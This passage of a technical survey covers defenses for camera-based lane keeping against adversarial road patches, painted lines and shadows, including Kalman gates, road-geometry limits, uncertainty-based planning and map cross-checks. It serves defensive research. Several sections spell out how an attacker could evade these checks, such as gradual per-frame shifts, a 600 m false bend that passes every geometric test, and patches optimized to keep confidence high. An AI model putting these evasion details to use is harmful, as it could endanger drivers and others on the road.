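| 85 km/h | 510 m | 360 m | 255 m |
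| 70 km/h | 360 m | 255 m | 180 m |
| 50 km/h | 180 m | 127 m | 90 m |

Motorway designers may use a bend radius two steps below the desirable minimum, or three steps below it in the lower of the two categories within each design speed. A motorway built for 120 km/h can therefore have a bend with a radius of 510 m, or about 360 m in the lower category if the series of radii continues. A plausibility check needs some margin beyond these figures because the standard covers only new and improved roads, and older roads may have sharper bends.

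The same standard limits how suddenly a bend can begin. It gives the length L of the transition between a straight and a bend as

L = V³ / (46.7 · q · R)

where q is the rate at which sideways acceleration builds up. It should not exceed 0.3 m/s³ and must not exceed 0.6 m/s³ in this calculation. If the result is longer than √(24R), designers should use √(24R) instead. On a road built for 120 km/h, a 600 m bend thus takes about 120 m to develop, or 3.6 seconds of driving. Some existing roads have no transitions, so an abrupt bend is suspicious but not impossible.

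Lane widths vary little. The standard's motorway lanes are 3.65 to 3.68 m wide, and its narrowest two-lane roads have 3 m lanes. On bends with a radius between 90 and 150 m, designers widen a standard lane by 0.3 m, spread evenly over a transition of roughly 50 m, so the width changes by about 6 mm per metre of road and the two lines remain nearly parallel. Exits, merges and roadworks are exceptions that a width check has to tolerate.

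A lane's position relative to the car also cannot change much between frames. At 120 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car advances 1.7 m per frame, so even if it points 2° away from the lane, its lateral offset changes by only 6 cm.

### How a Kalman filter tracks the lane

A Kalman filter combines these facts into a running estimate. It stores the lane's parameters along with a measure of how uncertain each one is. Elster and Henrysson (2026), in *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, a master's thesis supervised partly at Volvo, describe such a filter for roads where snow or wear hides the markings. They model the road ahead as five connected clothoids, each normally 40 m long. With a single clothoid, the filter repeats four steps:

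1. It predicts where the lane should be now. In a time step Δt at speed v, the car travels d = v·Δt and turns by r·Δt, where r is the yaw rate. The predicted offset is y₀ + d·sin φ, the heading is φ + κ₀d + ½cd² − r·Δt, and the curvature is κ₀ + c·d. Width and curvature change stay as they were. The filter also increases its uncertainty slightly, to allow for whatever the prediction leaves out.
2. It compares the prediction with the new detection. The difference ν between the measured and predicted sideways position of a line is the residual.
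3. It tests the residual against a gate. If the prediction has variance σ_p² and the detection has variance σ_m², it calculates ν² / (σ_p² + σ_m²). For a single point on a line, it rejects the detection if the result exceeds 5.02, a limit that normal measurement noise exceeds only 2.5% of the time.
4. If the detection passes, the filter moves its estimate from the prediction towards the detection by the fraction σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²). If the detection fails, the filter skips this step and carries the prediction forward.

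Elster and Henrysson test several points along each line together, which raises the limit but does not change the principle.

A rejection at this gate should not trigger an alarm, because the gate rejects 2.5% of good detections, or 1,800 an hour for each line, even when the noise assumptions are exactly right. These rejections do no harm only because the filter silently skips them.

Some filters do not model the car's motion. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) describes one that assumes the lane parameters stay about the same from frame to frame. Its designers justify this by the car's low speed and the high frame rate, and they added the filter because false detections were "not uncommon". On a motorway, such a filter would need a wider gate, because some of the difference between frames comes from the car's movement.

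### A half-metre jump

Suppose both reported lines suddenly move half a metre to the left. A simplified filter that tracks only the offset gives an estimate of the outcome. It uses Elster and Henrysson's noise values, which are 0.1 m per step for the prediction and 0.1 m for a fully confident detection close to the car. In steady driving, the prediction and detection variances add up to 0.026 m². Dividing the squared jump by this sum gives a test value of 0.25 / 0.026, or 9.5, so the filter rejects the jump. It would accept a jump of up to 0.36 m.

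If the lines stay in the wrong place, the gate soon accepts them, because each skipped update increases the filter's uncertainty and widens the gate. The filter rejects the first three frames but accepts the fourth, with a test value of 4.4, and its estimate moves 0.41 m towards the false lane in a single step. At 20 frames a second, the gate has delayed the attack by 0.15 seconds.

The filter accepts a less confident detection sooner. Elster and Henrysson divide the assumed measurement noise by the square of the detection's confidence, so at a confidence of 0.5 the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.4 m and the gate widens to about 1 m. The half-metre jump then passes the gate immediately. The filter gives it less weight, but the estimate still moves 0.32 m in four frames.

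These figures are for a filter that uses only the two camera lines. In the full version, road edges, barriers and map data still correct the estimate when the lane lines fail the test, so the gate stays narrow for longer. A developer can also assume less noise, but the filter then responds more slowly to real changes in the road. Elster and Henrysson tuned their values by hand for accuracy on ordinary roads and did not test attacks.

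### When the filter has accepted a false lane

Once a false lane has passed the gate, the filter's prediction step updates its position with the car's motion as precisely as it would for a real lane. When the camera detects the true lines again, they are about half a metre from the prediction, so the gate rejects them. An attacker who shifts the lines by a few centimetres per frame avoids triggering the gate at all, which is why some detectors add up small residuals over time.

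Never widening the gate would not solve the problem, because the filter would stay on its first estimate even when that estimate was wrong. The filter also cannot work without the camera for long. In one of Elster and Henrysson's recordings, snow covered almost all the lane markings and road edges, few measurements of any kind were available, and the filter's errors were high at every distance. The exact errors are uncertain because Elster and Henrysson measured them against a path rebuilt from the same car's sensors. Under a safer rule, the car would treat a run of rejections as a sign that either the camera or the filter has failed, and respond cautiously in either case.

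Other trackers handle mismatches in ways an attacker could also use. The curvature estimator in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) keeps its old estimate whenever the new points do not overlap with it, which is good protection as long as the old estimate is correct. *A Flexible Modeling Approach for Robust Multi-Lane Road Estimation* (2017) shifts the previous lane model to the car's new position and matches new detections to it. Markings that match nothing can start new lines, since real roads can gain lanes. The tracker could therefore add a false line as a separate lane after rejecting it as an update.

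Filters that assume parallel lines can also hide an attack from a plausibility check. *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017) fits one curve to all the markings and gives each lane only its own sideways offset. The filter in *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) tracks heading, offset and width, and when it loses one line, it briefly copies the other to the opposite side of the lane. This helps on worn roads, but if a patch hides one real line and bends the other, the filter copies the bent line and produces a perfectly parallel lane of normal width. A plausibility check should therefore examine the lines the model detects before any filter is applied.

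### A narrowing lane and two false bends

Suppose instead that the right line closes in on the left, so that a 3.65 m lane is 2.65 m wide 30 m ahead. The width shrinks by 33 mm per metre, more than five times the rate at which designers widen a lane on a bend. The filter also detects the change because it predicts a constant width. Elster and Henrysson assume a detection noise of 0.21 m at 30 m. Even if the prediction is as uncertain as the detection, the one-metre residual gives a test value of about 12, above the limit of 5.

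A lane-width check has to compare widths along the whole visible lane. If it compares only the width beside the car with that in the previous frame, it will miss a false narrowing, because the width changes by only 6 cm per frame at 120 km/h. Real lane closures can narrow just as quickly, so the whole-lane check will also flag some of them. An attacker gains little from narrowing the lane this way, because the middle of the lane moves by only half a metre.

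A bend with a 100 m radius fails more clearly at 120 km/h. Its radius is about a fifth of the 510 m in the British table. With 7% banking, the Australian formula gives a friction factor of 1.06, compared with 0.15 for the 510 m bend.

On a 50 km/h road, though, a radius of 100 m is within the permitted range, so the limit has to depend on speed. It also has to depend on the distance to the bend, because drivers often approach a sharp bend faster than they will take it. Braking from 120 to 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 150 m, so a tight bend that far ahead should not trigger an alarm. If the car is still travelling at 120 km/h when the bend appears to begin 30 m ahead, either the detection is false or the situation is already an emergency.

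A false bend can pass every check if both lines of a straight road appear to bend together, with the curvature building up over 120 m to a radius of 600 m. The radius is above the 510 m limit, the transition meets the standard, the lines are parallel and a normal width apart, and their position beside the car does not jump. A car that followed this bend at 120 km/h would reach the real lane line in about two seconds. Raising the limit to the desirable minimum of 1,020 m would stop this bend, but it would also reject real motorway bends. Attackers can already produce matching pairs of lines, such as the two parallel stripes of light in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*.

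Earlier frames offer some protection against a careless version of this attack. If the model reports a straight road and then a bend of 600 m radius starting at the car, the lane 60 m ahead moves sideways by 3 m, far outside the filter's gate. With a gradual transition from straight to bend, the lane moves by only 0.5 m, which the filter would accept because it is about the detection noise Elster and Henrysson assume at this distance.

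### Why paint agrees with the car's motion

Motion checks offer no protection against false markings that look plausible from the start. A painted false line does not move, so when the car drives forward or turns, the line's position relative to the car changes exactly as a real line's would and matches the tracking filter's prediction. The same is true of a shadow, which hardly moves in the few seconds a car takes to pass it.

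An error caused by a patch has no fixed position on the road, because the model calculates a new curve from each frame and nothing in its design keeps that curve in one place. Suppose that in every frame the model outputs a lane that begins straight ahead of the car and then bends with a 600 m radius. After the car drives straight on at 120 km/h for one second, a real bend would lie 3.3 m to the side at a point 30 m ahead, but the model still places it at 0.75 m. Comparing the current lane with the one from a second earlier would reveal this 2.6 m discrepancy. Between neighbouring frames, however, the difference is only 9 cm, which passes the gate. The longer comparison requires stored estimates that later detections have not altered.

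This evidence disappears once the car starts to follow the false lane. A circular bend looks the same from every point along it, so the reported lane then agrees with the car's yaw rate. A motion check therefore works best at the start of an attack, before the steering takes effect.

It is unknown how much a real patch attack would contradict the car's motion. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an early description of the road patch, already optimizes its patches over the car's whole approach. Recurrent lane detection models also smooth their output over time. An adaptive attacker could also optimize the patch for a false lane that stays fixed to the road, much as Tramèr and colleagues made two speech transcripts agree. The patch would then have to satisfy one more condition from every viewing position, but there appears to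 be no published test of how much harder this makes the attack.

The car's motion is also not known exactly. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) warns that cars are harder to model than drones or small robots, because tyre friction, air resistance and banking all affect them. It cites a finding that errors in the kinematic bicycle model, a common simplified model of a car, grow very fast at speeds such as 25 m/s or on bends. A lane filter avoids part of this problem by measuring the yaw rate instead of calculating it from the steering angle, but sensor errors still accumulate. If the yaw rate is wrong by 0.2° per second (an illustrative figure), the predicted lane at 30 m is off by about 16 cm after one second at 120 km/h. That error is tolerable when the filter compares lanes over one second, but it would grow too large over a much longer period.

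### Evidence from tracked objects

No published detector appears to test successive lane detections against the car's motion and report results under attack. Xu and colleagues' line verifier checks single images, and *MarMot* (2023), which monitors lane-keeping networks while they drive, also works on one frame at a time. It alters the image, for instance by mirroring it, and checks that the steering angle changes as expected. For a mirrored image, the angle should be the same size but in the opposite direction. This check would probably miss a painted line, since its mirror image is still a line, but it might catch a patch optimized for one orientation. *MarMot* acknowledges that the check could raise a false alarm if the network is wrong only on the altered image.

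Consistency checks are common elsewhere in driving software. Six of the nine defenses that Shen and colleagues reviewed are based on them, and all six detect attacks but do not correct their effects. The detector by Sahu and colleagues compares three overlapping cameras over two successive time steps. This comparison is suited to sudden disturbances, but a lane that bends gradually changes very little between two steps.

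Most of the work on longer sequences concerns objects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts from motion where objects should be and compares the predictions with lidar detections. A false object that appears from nowhere fails the comparison. PercepGuard checks whether the box around a tracked object moves and changes shape as an object of its class should. The version tested in *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow a target by camera, examines the last ten frames. At 20 frames a second, this takes half a second, longer than the 0.4 seconds available to start correcting for the dirty road patch. *FlyTrap* also reports fewer false alarms from PercepGuard than the original test on driving scenes did, and attributes the difference to using simpler recordings of single objects.

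Object trackers keep an object for several frames after the detector loses it, so *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes counting an attack only if it outlasts this period. The same reasoning applies to lanes, but waiting uses up time needed for the correction.

Attacks on objects often leave traces that a lane attack need not. In *FlyTrap*'s tests, a second detector, VOGUES, raised more alarms under attack than in normal tracking, because the pattern did not fool the object detector equally well in every frame. A bent lane doesn't have to vanish and reappear between frames. PercepGuard also relies on a variety of object classes, which lanes lack. It can flag a box labelled as a pedestrian if the box moves like a car, but a false lane line differs from a real one only in its path.

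The closest parallel is the attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which slightly shifts the boxes around vehicles without adding or removing any objects. The paper predicts that checks such as PercepGuard will have difficulty detecting these shifts, and it proposes testing whether a vehicle could physically make the resulting motion. The equivalent test for a lane is whether it meets road design limits, which the 600 m bend does.

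Combining evidence from many frames can catch attacks that look consistent in each frame. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data, where an attacker can falsify data about areas the receiving car cannot see. The attack evaded existing defenses in up to 100% of cases. A new check that corrects for motion and builds up a trust score for each sender rejected more than 90% of these attacks. A lane-keeping system has only its own camera as a source, so it cannot lower the camera's trust score without losing the lane.

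The road does not move, so a filter can predict a lane more precisely than it can predict a pedestrian or another car. Lanes are also easier to monitor because there are few lines to track. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, reports that the performance of one monitor, PerceMon, falls rapidly as the number of objects in a frame grows. This would hardly matter for the two lines of the car's own lane.

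## Planning and control that discount doubtful lane detections

When a check rejects a lane, the car still needs something to steer by in the next frame. A planner can instead keep using doubtful lane lines but give them less weight, and drive more cautiously until the doubt passes. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) adds such a defense to openpilot. Openpilot's model already outputs its confidence that each lane line is really there, and the defense uses this score as its trigger.

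### Lane confidence near a patch

In the defended version of openpilot, the model outputs a confidence score and 192 points for each lane line, and each point has a mean position and a standard deviation. The model also outputs a predicted path, a direct estimate of where the car should go. The planner takes a weighted average of the two lines and the predicted path, and relies more on the predicted path when confidence in the lines is low.

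In an earlier workshop paper, *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems* (2021), Liang, Jiao and colleagues recorded these confidence scores as a simulated car approached a dirty road patch that began about 40 m along the road. Confidence in both lines had dropped sharply by about 30 m, before the car visibly left its path. With no patch, or one too weak to move the car, confidence stayed almost level.

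At 72 km/h, those 10 m give half a second of warning before the car reaches the patch. The real margin may be smaller, because a car barely deviates in the first few tenths of a second after the wheel starts to turn.

openpilot's own response to the doubt did not help. As confidence in the lines fell, the planner gave more weight to the predicted path, but the patch had bent that path too.

### How the defense works

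Jiao and colleagues combine the two lines' confidence scores, c_l and c_r, into one:

c = c_l + c_r − c_l·c_r

If c falls below a threshold, the software treats the frame as doubtful and estimates how wrong each point on the lines could be. The estimate has two parts. Data variance reflects noise in the image, and the network learns to output it by minimizing

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is a point's true position, μ the predicted position and σ² the variance. A larger σ² softens the penalty for an error but increases the first term, so the network does best when σ² matches its typical squared error.

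Model variance reflects gaps in the training data. The software estimates it by running the network 20 times on the same frame, each time switching off a random 20% of the units in certain layers (a technique called dropout), and calculating the variance of the 20 outputs. It then adds the data variance to get the total variance. The software can still process about 20 frames a second.

It then moves each line inward by one standard deviation to allow for error, shifting the left line to the right and the right line to the left. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the adjusted lines usually meet ahead and enclose a roughly triangular safe area. The margin is modest, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, the true line still lies inside the adjusted one at about one point in six.

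The planner next blends the adjusted lines, p_l and p_r, with openpilot's ordinary path, p_o. If S_l and S_r are the sums of the standard deviations along each line, the new path is

p = (1 − c)·p_w + c·p_o, with p_w = (S_r·p_l + S_l·p_r) / (S_l + S_r)

The paper's pseudocode applies this step when confidence is high, but the text makes clear that it is meant for low confidence.

If uncertainty grows with distance in the same proportion on both sides, the shifts from the two margins cancel out in the path p_w. The blend then helps mainly by reducing the influence of the predicted path. If openpilot normally gives the predicted path a weight of 1 − c, the blend lowers that weight from 70% to 21% at a confidence of 0.3.

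The formula also moves the car towards the more certain line. Applied as written, it puts p_w 0.9 m left of the centre of a 3.6 m lane if the right line is three times as uncertain as the left.

Three further measures support the blend:

- **Stored frames.** The software keeps the model's output for the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds. When the current frame is doubtful, the planner uses the lines from the most confident of the seven.
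- **Steering cost.** openpilot chose its steering by model predictive control (MPC), which simulates the next few seconds and picks the commands with the lowest cost. The cost includes a term for each line that grows exponentially as the car approaches it. The defense calculates these terms from the adjusted lines, so a margin of 0.5 m makes a term about 1.65 times as large.
- **Braking.** The car slows at a fixed maximum rate until it reaches a minimum speed.

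In the preprint's pseudocode, the car starts braking at the first doubtful frame. But in the published version, the stored frame's confidence replaces the current frame's, so the car starts braking only when all seven frames are doubtful, about 0.3 seconds later.

### Results in simulation and on recorded roads

Jiao and colleagues tested the defense in a closed-loop simulation at 72 km/h, with patches at three distances from the car's starting point. They also varied the share of each patch that carried the adversarial pattern. The car's maximum deviation ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 m with openpilot alone and from 0.1 to 0.4 m with the defense. The table shows the reduction for each setting.

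| Share of patch with pattern | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

With the defense, the car stayed within the 0.735 m available on a highway, but a deviation of 0.4 m exceeds the 0.285 m available on a local road. The local-road comparison is rough, because 72 km/h is fast for such a road and the same steering error moves a slower car less.

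The second test used recorded images of a straight four-lane highway, with software redrawing each frame as the car moved. The defense reduced the maximum deviation by about 67%, from more than 1.5 m to roughly half a metre. Part of this reduction came from storing recent frames. Because the recording fixed the car's speed, the defense achieved the reduction without braking.

These are good results for software that needs no additional sensor, and they measure the car's movement, which is what matters. However, the study reports neither the confidence threshold nor how often confidence falls below it on ordinary roads. Worn paint, snow and intersections can all make lane lines hard to detect. If a car travelling at 72 km/h meets one such stretch every 10 km (an illustrative figure), it brakes unnecessarily about seven times an hour.

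### If the attacker keeps confidence high

The defense depends on attacks lowering the model's confidence. The patches in these tests did so, but they were optimized only to bend the undefended system's path, not to keep confidence high as well.

An adaptive attacker can also optimize the pattern to keep confidence high. The same network produces both the confidence and the lane lines, so the attacker can calculate directly how each part of the pattern affects confidence. The 20 random dropout runs would not prevent this, because the planner ignores the variance while confidence stays above the threshold. Jiao and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their results do not show how much steering error an attacker would have to give up to keep confidence high.

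The formula for combined confidence makes the attacker's task easier because only one bent line has to stay convincing. The combined confidence c is never lower than the higher of the two lines' scores, so if one line has a confidence of 0.9, c is at least 0.9 even when the model no longer detects the other line at all.

False markings may score highly without special optimization. The score measures confidence that a lane line is present, and a freshly painted false line looks clearly like a lane line, so it could well score higher than a worn real one.

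An attack can also last longer than the period the stored frames cover. One simulated attack used a 96 m patch, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 72 km/h. The seven stored frames cover only 0.35 seconds, so for most of the crossing they all show the patch. The planner then picks the most confident of seven attacked frames, which may be the one where the attack worked best. An attacker who produces one confident false lane in every seven frames could keep the planner using false lanes. The other measures must therefore have provided most of the protection against long patches.

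### Holding the path, braking, stopping or alerting the driver

Besides low confidence, any of the checks described so far could raise an alarm, and the car must respond safely even when the alarm is false.

**Holding the last trusted path.** The car can follow a stored path and use its speed and yaw rate to track its own position along it. openpilot planned about 100 m ahead, so a stored path can last several seconds. Errors in the yaw rate limit how long this is safe. With an error of 0.2° per second, as in the earlier example, a car at 72 km/h drifts sideways by

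½ · 20 · 0.0035 · t² metres

after t seconds. If it starts holding its path 10 m before a 36 m patch, it has drifted about 0.18 m by the far end. Over a 96 m patch, it drifts almost a metre, which is too far even on a highway.

Keeping to the stored path after a false alarm does little harm if the road continues as expected. At roadworks, though, the model may be unsure because the lane has moved, and the stored path could lead into the closed lane. Keeping to the stored path also fails if that path was already wrong, for example because an attack bent it gradually.

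Braking alone cannot keep the car in its lane, because an attack takes effect too quickly. Suppose the wheel turns at a constant rate and the car begins to brake from 72 km/h at the same moment. After 0.9 seconds, braking at 3 m/s² reduces the deviation by about 16%, and braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt, reduces it by about 40%. Slowing still gives the driver more time and makes a collision less severe.

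Hard braking after a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h and the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by 50 m. Gentle braking is much less dangerous but gives less protection in the first second.

LD3, a defense against attacks on a car's positioning, responds to an attack by stopping the car in its lane. Braking at 3 m/s² from 72 km/h takes 6.7 seconds and 67 m, and the car needs a path to follow until it has stopped. If it follows a stored path with the same yaw-rate error, it drifts about half a metre.

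A car that stops in a live lane endangers everyone behind it, including drivers who rely on assistance software. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the American road safety agency is investigating crashes into stopped vehicles, in which 11 people were also injured. According to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, the agency still has to verify whether the system was active in each case. The investigation does not concern attacks, but it illustrates why stopping the car in its lane is a dangerous response to an alarm. An attacker could also exploit this response, since a pattern would only need to lower the detector's confidence to stop traffic.

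**Alerting the driver.** A false alert is the least dangerous of the four at first, although a startled driver may jerk the wheel. Frequent false alerts teach drivers to ignore the warning or turn the system off. An alert alone also comes too late, as the earlier timing calculation showed.

Holding the path can give the driver the extra time they need. In the 2.5 seconds a driver may need, the car in this example drifts about 0.22 m, which is within the limit even for a local road. Braking gently meanwhile would add little risk. This combination is the most sensible response for a car with an attentive driver, provided the alarm comes before the stored path is corrupted.

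### openpilot no longer steers by lane lines

The openpilot versions used in most patch tests are now several generations old. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, its first models that drove without using lane lines date from 2021. These models learn from human driving and output a path directly. At first, users could choose whether openpilot used lane lines. In 2022, version 0.8.15 made driving without them the default and removed lane-line positions from all driving logic.

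*Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) attributes openpilot's success to this end-to-end design. The paper reconstructs the training process because comma.ai had not published it or the full training data. Outside researchers who want to retrain the model as a defense face the same problem.

Later versions removed more of the old pipeline. The model has output a desired curvature directly since version 0.9.6, according to *openpilot 0.9.7*. The 2025 release notes for *openpilot 0.10* state that comma.ai removed MPC from training, having already removed it from steering in the car.

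In openpilot 0.11, released in March 2026, a small neural network computes the steering and acceleration from the last two seconds of input, at five frames a second. comma.ai trained it in a world model, a larger network that generates realistic driving video and predicts how the scene changes when the car steers or brakes. Another network still detects lane lines, but openpilot only displays them to the driver.

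False markings can still mislead the car after this change. The road test of the shadow attack described earlier used openpilot 0.9.5, released after comma.ai removed lane lines from planning, and the car followed the false stripes out of its narrow mock lane. A network that learns from human drivers presumably learns to follow lane markings, even if no separate step turns them into curves. The older patch results do not show how version 0.11 would respond to a patch, because an attacker would need to optimize a new one for the new network.

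Several defenses lose their input, or their influence on steering, when a network outputs a path or curvature directly:

- The defense by Jiao and colleagues has no lane-based path to blend and no MPC cost to change. Confidence in the displayed lines could still trigger an alarm, but it no longer indicates how reliable the steering is.
- A line verifier or certified lane segmentation can protect the displayed lines without affecting where the car goes.
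- Checks on lane width and parallel lines have nothing to measure in a single path. Limits on curvature still apply, and software can still compare successive paths with the car's motion.

Filters, patch detectors and adversarial training still work in principle, because they act on the image or the network. Developers can also adapt part of the uncertainty method by running the driving network several times with dropout and measuring how much the predicted path varies. If it varies widely, the car can keep following an earlier path, slow down and alert the driver.

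The displayed lines could provide a new check on the planned path, which should normally run between them. The check would have to allow for lane changes, exits and roadworks. It might miss patches, because in Liang and colleagues' simulation both lane lines and the predicted path leaned the same way. But those three outputs came from one network, whereas an attack on version 0.11 would have to mislead two networks in the same direction to evade the check.

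## Maps and satellite positioning as a check on detected lanes

A patch or sticker on the road doesn't alter a map the car has already downloaded. If the camera detects a bend where the map shows a straight road, the disagreement may reveal the attack. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the false lane looks, so it can catch a neatly painted line as well as an optimized patch. It also suits networks that output a path instead of lane lines, because software can compare the path with the mapped lane.

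The check works only if the map is current, the car knows its position and heading, and the attacker cannot alter any of these.

### Placing the car in a mapped lane

An HD map gives the position of each lane line to within centimetres or decimetres. Before software can compare those lines with the camera's, it has to work out where the car is in the mapped lane. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, do this in four steps:

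1. The software estimates the car's position and collects the nearby lane segments from the map. Each segment is a short straight line between two stored points.
2. It draws a perpendicular from the car to each segment and keeps those segments where the perpendicular lands between the two end points.
3. It takes the shortest of the remaining distances, d₀.
4. It corrects for the angle between the lane's direction θ₁ and the car's heading θ₂, which gives d = d₀ / cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

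The camera measures the same distance independently, and the residual is the difference between the two measurements. Chen and colleagues use the residual to detect false GPS signals, so they treat the camera as the reliable source. Their detector flagged a constant false offset immediately and a slowly growing one after 0.6 seconds. A lane-keeping system could use the same residual to detect false lanes, but the residual at a single point doesn't show which source is wrong.

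Comparing whole curves reveals more. If the estimated position is off sideways by e_y metres and the heading by e_θ radians, and an attack adds a false curvature Δκ, the map and the camera differ at distance x by roughly

r(x) = e_y + e_θ·x + ½·Δκ·x²

A position error causes the same offset at every distance, while the offset from a heading error grows in proportion to distance and the offset from a false bend grows with the square of distance.

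Sideways position and heading need the most accuracy. A typical smartphone-grade receiver is accurate to within 4.9 m, more than the width of a lane. A heading error of 1° moves the mapped lane by half a metre at a distance of 30 m. Errors in position along the road matter less. On a bend with a 500 m radius, placing the car 5 m too far forward turns the mapped lane by only 0.6°.

Self-driving cars can meet these demands. Baidu's positioning software, which combines GPS, lidar and motion sensors, is accurate to 5.4 cm. Suppose the heading is accurate to 0.1° and the camera has the 0.21 m noise at 30 m that Elster and Henrysson assume. The combined error at that distance is about 0.22 m, nearly all of it from the camera. At 72 km/h, a false bend that requires a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² differs from the map by 3.4 m at 30 m, about 15 times the error.

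An accurate position also shows when the car is leaving the mapped lane, whatever the camera detects. An alarm set at five times the 5.4 cm position error would sound after 0.27 m of drift. In a full-speed patch attack, the car drifts that far in about 0.64 seconds, and the alarm would come too late to keep it in its lane. However, the mismatch between the detected lane ahead and the map would already have revealed such an attack. The drift alarm is therefore most useful against gentle false bends, including the 600 m bend described earlier, which passed every geometric check.

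### Super Cruise and BlueCruise

In their paper on the dirty road patch, Sato and colleagues suggested checking detected lanes against an HD map, which they considered more feasible than fitting lidar to every car. To their knowledge, production Level 2 systems did not generally use such maps, which are costly to build and maintain. They quoted Tesla calling the approach "non-scalable".

General Motors was already an exception. Its hands-free highway system, Super Cruise, launched with a lidar-scanned map, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise*. GM still uses such maps. Its article *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* explains that HD maps downloaded to each vehicle show which lane markings to expect and let the car determine its position down to the lane.

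GM comes closest to describing a map check in *On the job*, a profile of one of its mapping specialists. The specialist says the company allows hands-free driving "when the maps and the sensors agree". This could mean that software compares each detected lane line with the map, or only that the car confirms it is on the mapped road. It is also unclear how closely the maps and sensors must agree and what happens if they stop agreeing in the middle of a bend.

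In GM's technical descriptions, the map and the camera mostly have separate tasks. According to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, corrected GPS and map data locate the vehicle, while the windshield camera detects the marked lanes. *How machine learning makes Super Cruise smarter every day* explains that, for automatic lane changes, the software takes road curvature from the map and lane geometry from the cameras. GM's *Autonomous Driving* lists map data among the inputs used to identify lane markings, which suggests that the map also influences lane detection. Super Cruise therefore has the information needed to check detected lanes against the map, but GM's descriptions do not establish that it rejects a lane line for contradicting the map.

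Ford describes a simpler role for the map in its hands-free system, BlueCruise. According to Ford's FAQ, the car must be in a "Blue Zone" defined by its connected maps, and its sensors must see the lane lines clearly. HERE Technologies, whose platform Ford uses to create the map, also says the map is meant to show cars where hands-free driving is available. Ford reports in *Designed for Trust* (2026) that the zones cover 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada. A map used only to define these zones does not protect against a sticker inside one.

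### LaneGuard and ordinary road maps

Most cars with lane keeping have neither an HD map nor centimetre-accurate positioning. Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, tested whether an ordinary navigation map and a smartphone-grade GPS receiver would be enough. Their detector, LaneGuard, compares the shape of the road with the shape of the detected lane:

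1. It takes the planned route from OpenStreetMap or Google Maps and smooths it into a curve.
2. It calculates the car's heading from its last two positions and rotates the route to match the car's view.
3. It shifts the route sideways until it passes through the car, because ordinary maps usually show the centre of the road and not the individual lanes.
4. It measures the area between the shifted route and the detected lane centre over the next 20 m, and raises an alarm if the area exceeds a threshold.

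If R(x) is the shifted route and C(x) the detected lane centre, the area is

δ = ∫₀²⁰ |R(x) − C(x)| dx

Sato and colleagues tested LaneGuard on the 80 dirty road patch scenarios, simulating two seconds of driving in each. They compared the two public maps with two substitutes for a map:

| Source of the route | Detection rate | Threshold | Average area, attacked | Average area, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
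| OpenStreetMap | 89% | 89.8 m² | 141.1 m² | 28.6 m² |
| Google Maps | 89% | 92.3 m² | 143.1 m² | 33.1 m² |
| Recorded human driving | 85% | 74.2 m² | 141.0 m² | 28.8 m² |
| Path simulated from lane detections | 76% | 125.7 m² | 142.9 m² | 43.3 m² |

The detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Sato and colleagues chose the best threshold for each source on the same scenarios they used to measure the rates. Without smoothing, the detection rate fell to 65% for Google Maps, whose routes consist of many slightly scattered points. OpenStreetMap, which has fewer points, did slightly better without smoothing, at 91%.

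The false alarm test used the first second of each of 11,558 clips of ordinary driving faster than 45 km/h. With the OpenStreetMap threshold, LaneGuard flagged 12% of frames, or about seven minutes of every hour. The rate could be higher in unfiltered driving, because the test excluded clips in which a path simulated from the detected lanes strayed a metre or more from the human driver's path. This removed lane changes and turns, but probably also some of the poorer lane detections.

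Sato and colleagues found two common causes of false alarms. In one example, LaneGuard matched the car to the wrong point on the map, so the route began to curve while the road stayed straight for about another 100 m. In the other, the car pointed slightly left of the road's direction, which made the whole route appear to swing away. They attribute the average mismatch in normal driving to the 4.9 m accuracy of GPS. But the third step removes any constant sideways error, so heading errors and wrong matches along the road are more likely causes. Each degree of heading error adds about 3.5 m² to the area.

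Sato and colleagues also tried combining the areas from several frames, using the mean, median, minimum or maximum, but none improved the results overall. The minimum slightly reduced false alarms but caused LaneGuard to miss many more attacks. They suggest that the smoothed route and the heading assumption produce similar areas in neighbouring frames, so averaging has little to correct. The area is also always positive, so an error to the left in one frame cannot cancel an error to the right in the next. Averaging the signed gap between the curves might work better if the errors change direction.

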